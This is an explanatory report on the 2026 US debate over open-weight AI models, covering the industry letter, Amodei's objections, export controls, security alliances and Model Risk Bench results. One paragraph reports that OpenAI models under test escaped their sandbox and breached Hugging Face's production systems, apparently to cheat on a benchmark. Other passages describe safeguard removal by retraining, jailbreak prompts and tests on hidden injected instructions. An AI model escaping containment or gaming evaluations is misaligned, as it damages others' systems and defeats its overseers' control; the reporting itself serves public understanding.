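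On July 23, nearly 200 startups asked the White House not to restrict open models. The next day, 25 companies and organisations published a longer appeal, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which Huang shared in his first post on X. The signatories defended open weights in general and did not mention China or Moonshot, so both companies that wanted to build American open models and companies that wanted to keep using Chinese ones could sign it.

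### Who signed

The first 25 signatories included Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM and Hugging Face. Five now belong to the coalition: Black Forest Labs, CrowdStrike, Mistral, Perplexity and Reflection. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic did not sign at first, but Google and OpenAI joined over the following weekend, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*. The letter doesn't commit signatories to publishing a model.

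Microsoft's copy of the letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) listed more than 270 signatories by August 3. Anthropic was not among them, and there is no evidence that it has signed since.

Nine of the sixteen coalition companies had signed the letter by then: the original five plus Databricks, LangChain, Nous Research and Prime Intellect. Cursor had not signed, but its current owner, SpaceX, had. The other six that had not signed were Sarvam, Thinking Machines, H Company, NAVER Cloud, ReversingLabs and Veracode. Their absence is probably weak evidence of their views. Thinking Machines and NAVER joined the Open Secure AI Alliance, another Nvidia campaign for open models. A letter about American leadership was also an odd fit for an Indian or South Korean company, although Mistral, which is French, signed it.

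### Control over one's own AI

The signatories argue that an organisation running its own model keeps control of its data, can adapt the model and won't be locked into one supplier. Briski made a similar case to European customers in October, recommending models they could run "on infrastructure they control".

The US government provided the best evidence for this argument. On June 12, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person, even one living in the United States. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers worldwide (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). An insurer in Munich or Ohio that had built its claims agent on Fable would have lost it abruptly, while one running Nemotron on its own servers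 would not have been affected.

Two people told CNBC that the administration went further in July and began dictating which companies could use the newest closed models. ChinaTechNews carried the story as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). A White House official replied that the government doesn't approve releases.

But Nemotron offers only limited control. Its users still depend on an American company for the next version, and usually for chips, which Washington can also restrict. A government that mainly worries about American pressure would be no safer with Nemotron than with Mistral's models or Qwen.

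### American leadership

The signatories want to judge American leadership by whether the country builds an open ecosystem that spreads into every sector, rather than by "one frontier AI model". Just Security published a fuller version of the argument, which is that most governments, universities and startups will never be able to build a frontier model, and many can't afford to depend entirely on closed ones. They will therefore build on open models, and if the United States stops publishing them, they will use China's.

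China was courting the same users. On July 17, President Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai that AI should be "a symphony of global cooperation" and offered developing countries 5,000 places in AI training courses. A day earlier, 29 countries had agreed to found an AI cooperation organisation based in the city, as Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Jensen Huang just used his first ever X post*.

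This is a good argument against restricting American open models. It is a much weaker argument for letting American companies use Chinese ones, which was what officials were debating. It also depends on people wanting to use American open models, and in July the most powerful open model was China's Kimi K3. The coalition is supposed to supply a better American alternative, but so far Nvidia has only previewed it.

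### Competition and distillation

The signatories also argue that open weights create competition between developers, cloud companies and chip makers, which brings prices down. They expect customers to use cheap specialised models for most work and pay for the most capable ones only when a problem needs them.

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works at OpenAI, objects that open weights discourage companies from investing in frontier models. The likely reason is that anyone can sell access to a published model, so its developer may never recover the cost of training. Ball also predicts that if open models prevail, they will lead to "full AI communism", in which governments supply AI as a public service. The International Center for Law & Economics replies that Ball misunderstands how markets create value, and recommends keeping a mix of open and closed models.

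Nvidia avoids the problem Ball raises because it can pay for Nemotron from chip sales. Mistral and Reflection can't, so the objection applies more to them.

The signatories also defend distillation as a normal way to improve a model. Nvidia has an interest in this position because it trained Ultra partly on the output of MiniMax, Qwen, DeepSeek and GPT-OSS models. These are all open-weight, whereas the accusation against Moonshot concerns a closed model. The signatories accept that unlawful copying from closed models is a legitimate concern and want narrow legal and commercial remedies for it.

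### Security through outside inspection

The signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks". But they argue that attackers will use advanced AI anyway, so defenders need comparable models. Outside researchers can examine an open model and find weaknesses that only the developer could look for in a closed one. If a few companies hold all the advanced models, a breach or failure at any of them could do great damage.

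A security incident that July gave supporters of open weights an example. During a test, OpenAI models broke out of their sandbox, exploited a previously unknown vulnerability and got into Hugging Face's production systems, apparently to cheat on a benchmark. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack, closed models refused to help because they couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker. Hugging Face then used GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model running on its own machines, to analyse more than 17,000 actions from the attack, according to Nvidia's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance*.

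The incident is good evidence that defenders sometimes need a model that no supplier can withhold. It is weaker evidence for the value of inspection, because Hugging Face needed to run GLM, not study its weights. GLM was also useful because it would work with attack material, which would make it useful to attackers too.

The signatories compare open weights with open-source software, whose users have found and fixed flaws for decades. The comparison only partly works. Programmers can read source code, but nobody can yet read a large model's weights in the same way, although researchers can run experiments on them. When a flaw in a program is fixed, users who install the new version are safer. A developer can also publish a safer version of a model, but somebody who wants to misuse the model will keep the old file.

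### What Amodei objects to

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on the company's website on July 27. He wrote that Anthropic had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and called models without dangerous capabilities a public good.

His greatest fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States and use it for military superiority or repression. He considers open weights irrelevant to this, since the most dangerous model might be one that China trains in secret and gives only to its army and security services.

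He also fears that people will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, and that the models may pursue aims their developers didn't intend. He does think open weights are riskier for these dangers, but he sees no use in banning legitimate American businesses from using them, because the attackers are unlikely to be among those businesses.

Amodei agrees with the signatories that open weights widen access, give customers more control and strengthen competition in some uses. He disagrees that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He worries that a capable model could quickly help someone turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials, while a defence would take years to produce and distribute even in the best case. Defenders with the same model would still need factories and clinical trials.

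He therefore wants mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. Less capable models, such as those from startups and universities, would be exempt. The signatories prefer protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms". The difference matters most for open weights. If a closed model turns out to be dangerous after release, its developer can add a filter or switch it off, but evidence of harm from an open model would come too late for its developer to do either.

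David Sacks, a White House AI adviser, calls Amodei's strategy "regulatory capture", according to Fortune (2026). He means that Anthropic is using fear to obtain rules that only it can easily meet, which would eliminate startups and open models. Expensive testing does favour large companies, and Anthropic would benefit from weaker open competitors. But Amodei's exemption would protect most small developers, and Nvidia could easily afford the tests.

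### Recall, safeguards and monitoring

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) makes the technical case against open weights in more detail, listing 16 unsolved problems. The researchers, who include people from Hugging Face and the UK AI Security Institute, acknowledge that open weights allow more open research and testing. But anyone can modify the weights, use them without oversight and spread them irreversibly, and there is little research on safety tools made for open-weight models.

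Releasing a model's weights is irreversible, as the signatories admit in their letter. In June, Anthropic could disable Fable for everyone because it held the only weights. If Nvidia discovered that Ultra could help make a biological weapon, it could delete its own download page, but every existing copy would still work.

Safeguards on open models are weak because anyone with the weights can remove them through further training. If a developer has trained a model to refuse to explain how to make a nerve agent, someone else can train it to answer. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) adds that users can get round safeguards with cleverly worded prompts. This works on closed models too, but their developers can respond by changing the model or blocking the user. Nvidia replies that the risks "do not disappear in closed systems", and that developers should combine openness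 with strong safeguards, clear rules against misuse and rapid repairs. These measures would not stop someone who has removed the safeguards from a private copy.

Protecting users' privacy conflicts with monitoring for misuse. An insurer may choose an open model because no outside company can read its claims files, but a criminal running the same model gets the same privacy. The developer of a closed model can notice that a customer is asking the model to attack a hospital's network and close the account, though it may miss many such customers.

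However, AI laboratories' usage data shows that people already try to use closed models for cyberattacks and biological attacks, according to The Decoder. Restricting open weights would therefore not remove the problem. But the laboratories have this data only because the requests pass through their own machines, and a developer gets no comparable records when its model runs on a private server.

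Tests suggest that the most dangerous abilities appear in closed models first. In July, British and American government testers found Kimi K3 significantly weaker at cyberattacks than other frontier models, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). The UK AI Security Institute found that open models trail the frontier by a few months in cybersecurity, The Decoder reported. Defenders can use those months to repair their systems, but a few months might be far too short to prepare for a biological weapon.

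Releasing Nemotron's weights has so far added little risk, because attackers can already download several Chinese models that are stronger than Ultra. Nvidia will lose this defence if the coalition succeeds and Nemotron 4 is better than every other open model at something dangerous.

### The Open Secure AI Alliance

Nvidia launched the Open Secure AI Alliance on July 27, the day Amodei replied. Its members plan to develop and share open tools for finding and fixing flaws in software and AI agents. It began with about 27 companies, and Nvidia now lists more than 120. Nine belong to the Nemotron Coalition: CrowdStrike, Databricks, LangChain, Mistral, NAVER, Nous Research, Perplexity, Reflection and Thinking Machines.

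The members have contributed some useful software. Nvidia contributed NOOA, a research framework intended to make an agent's behaviour easier to test, trace and audit. Hugging Face offered Safetensors, a file format for weights that prevents a downloaded model from running hidden code. Microsoft contributed MDASH, which uses several AI agents to find software bugs, argue about them and prove they are exploitable.

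These tools should help an insurer run an agent safely. They do much less to stop a criminal who runs a modified model on a private server, because the criminal can leave out the permissions and logs. The alliance is also a political campaign. In its founding post, Nvidia asked policymakers to treat open models as "defensive assets, not liabilities".

### What Model Risk Bench tests

Model Risk Bench deals with the model itself. It grew out of guidance on open-weight risks that Microsoft and Nvidia published in October. *Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments* (Scovetta, 2026) introduced that guidance. Nvidia presented Model Risk Bench as new on December 1, but Scale AI, a data company that built some of the tests, dates the first release to October.

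The bench combines shared definitions of risks, tests to measure them and post-training methods to reduce them. A company can test several models, choose one, train it to behave better and test it again. Cisco contributed models and tools for code security, tool calls, personal data, harmful content and tracing where a model came from, according to IT之家's *助力AI管控* (2026). The interpretability company Goodfire is working with Nvidia on monitors that look for signs of harmful intent in a model's internal activity. These monitors could allow a more precise response than a refusal.

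Scale AI wrote new tests for risks that no public test covered. Each test pairs requests the model should decline with similar, legitimate requests it should complete, since a model could otherwise get a perfect safety score by refusing everything. The table shows results from Scale AI's *Scale and NVIDIA Make Open Models Mission-Ready* (2026).

| Test | Model | Before post-training | After |
|---|---|---|---|
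| Harmful answers to hostile prompts (risk score, lower is better) | Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 25.8 | 15.3 |
| Declining to sort job candidates by religion, immigration status or age | Nemotron 3.5 Bolt | 8% | 59% |
| Ignoring hidden instructions meant to waste tokens | Nemotron 3.5 Bolt | 47% | 93% |

The hiring result is encouraging because Bolt still completed 99.8 percent of the lawful tasks, and the improvement carried over to tenant screening, which was not in its training. But Bolt still complied with about four in ten of the improper requests, so an insurer would need other checks before letting it handle applications.

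The risk score in the table's first row comes from FORTRESS, an existing Scale test with 500 hostile prompts about subjects such as chemical weapons, terrorism and fraud. Scale Labs describes them as single-turn, so the test doesn't cover an attacker who persists through a long conversation or retrains the model. Scale sells post-training, so it has an interest in showing large improvements.

Scale says each round of training took only a small amount of computing power. Someone who wanted to make Nemotron less safe could probably do it with about as little, and Nvidia's current licence would allow it. The bench can therefore protect companies from mistakes and outside manipulation, but it can't restrain a user who wants the model to misbehave.

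Scale's results do not cover Nemotron 3 Ultra. Nvidia used a safety specialist as one of Ultra's teachers, which should make the model refuse dangerous requests more often, but users can remove the refusals, as they can with the smaller models.

Nvidia also has an older framework for assessing dangerous capabilities, the 2025 *Frontier AI Risk Assessment*. In it, Nvidia wrote that it was not then developing frontier models and promised to review the framework regularly. The coalition's stated aim is to build such models, but Nvidia's announcements about the coalition don't seem to set a level of danger at which the company would withhold one.

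### Whether a rule could stop a release

No federal rule appears to block the release of Nemotron 4. In June, President Trump signed an executive order that lets the government examine certain models during the 30 days before their release. On August 4, the White House gave AI companies a framework for these examinations that excludes American open-weight models, Xinhua reported in *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), citing people who spoke to US media. The framework asks developers to voluntarily submit closed American models with the most advanced cyber capabilities.

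According to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), the framework states that it does not restrict open models after release, though the White House could later include an open model if it became capable enough. For now, the checks apply only to models that a developer can still withdraw. Tech Policy Press published a criticism of the July campaign on similar grounds, arguing that banning open models is "a terrible idea" but that their developers should still have to reduce foreseeable risks.

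The Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic's hosted models in June, and it could conceivably try to use them on weights before publication. Khawam argues that such controls can work only if applied at the right points, because developers lose control of the weights once they publish them.

### Chinese models and chip exports

As of October, the administration had not banned Chinese models, put their makers on the Entity List over distillation, or issued a general policy on distillation, according to Zhou (2026) in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action*. Meanwhile, Anthropic made distillation harder by preventing users from altering a conversation's history to extract the model's reasoning.

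In November, officials were considering a milder measure that would require companies to disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models, three people told Reuters in a story that ChinaTechNews ran as *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026). The measure would affect companies such as Airbnb, which uses Qwen for its customer service agent. It was unclear whether the idea had much support. If it became a rule, an insurer that didn't want to explain a Chinese model to its customers would have a new reason to choose Nemotron, even if the Chinese model worked better.

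Amodei and Nvidia have more directly opposed interests on chips. He wants the United States to stop selling powerful chips to China and crack down on smuggling, because he thinks China can't build more powerful models than America's without American chips. The July signatories left chip exports out of their letter. *Nvidia debuts new AI models at GTC Washington* (Martindale, 2026) reports that by December, the government had closed routes for smuggling GPUs to China and the price of renting them in Asia had fallen.

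Nvidia already expects no sales of data center processors in China. But smugglers get their chips from buyers in other countries, so the crackdown could reduce Nvidia's sales there. The crackdown could also slow the Chinese laboratories whose open models compete with Nemotron.
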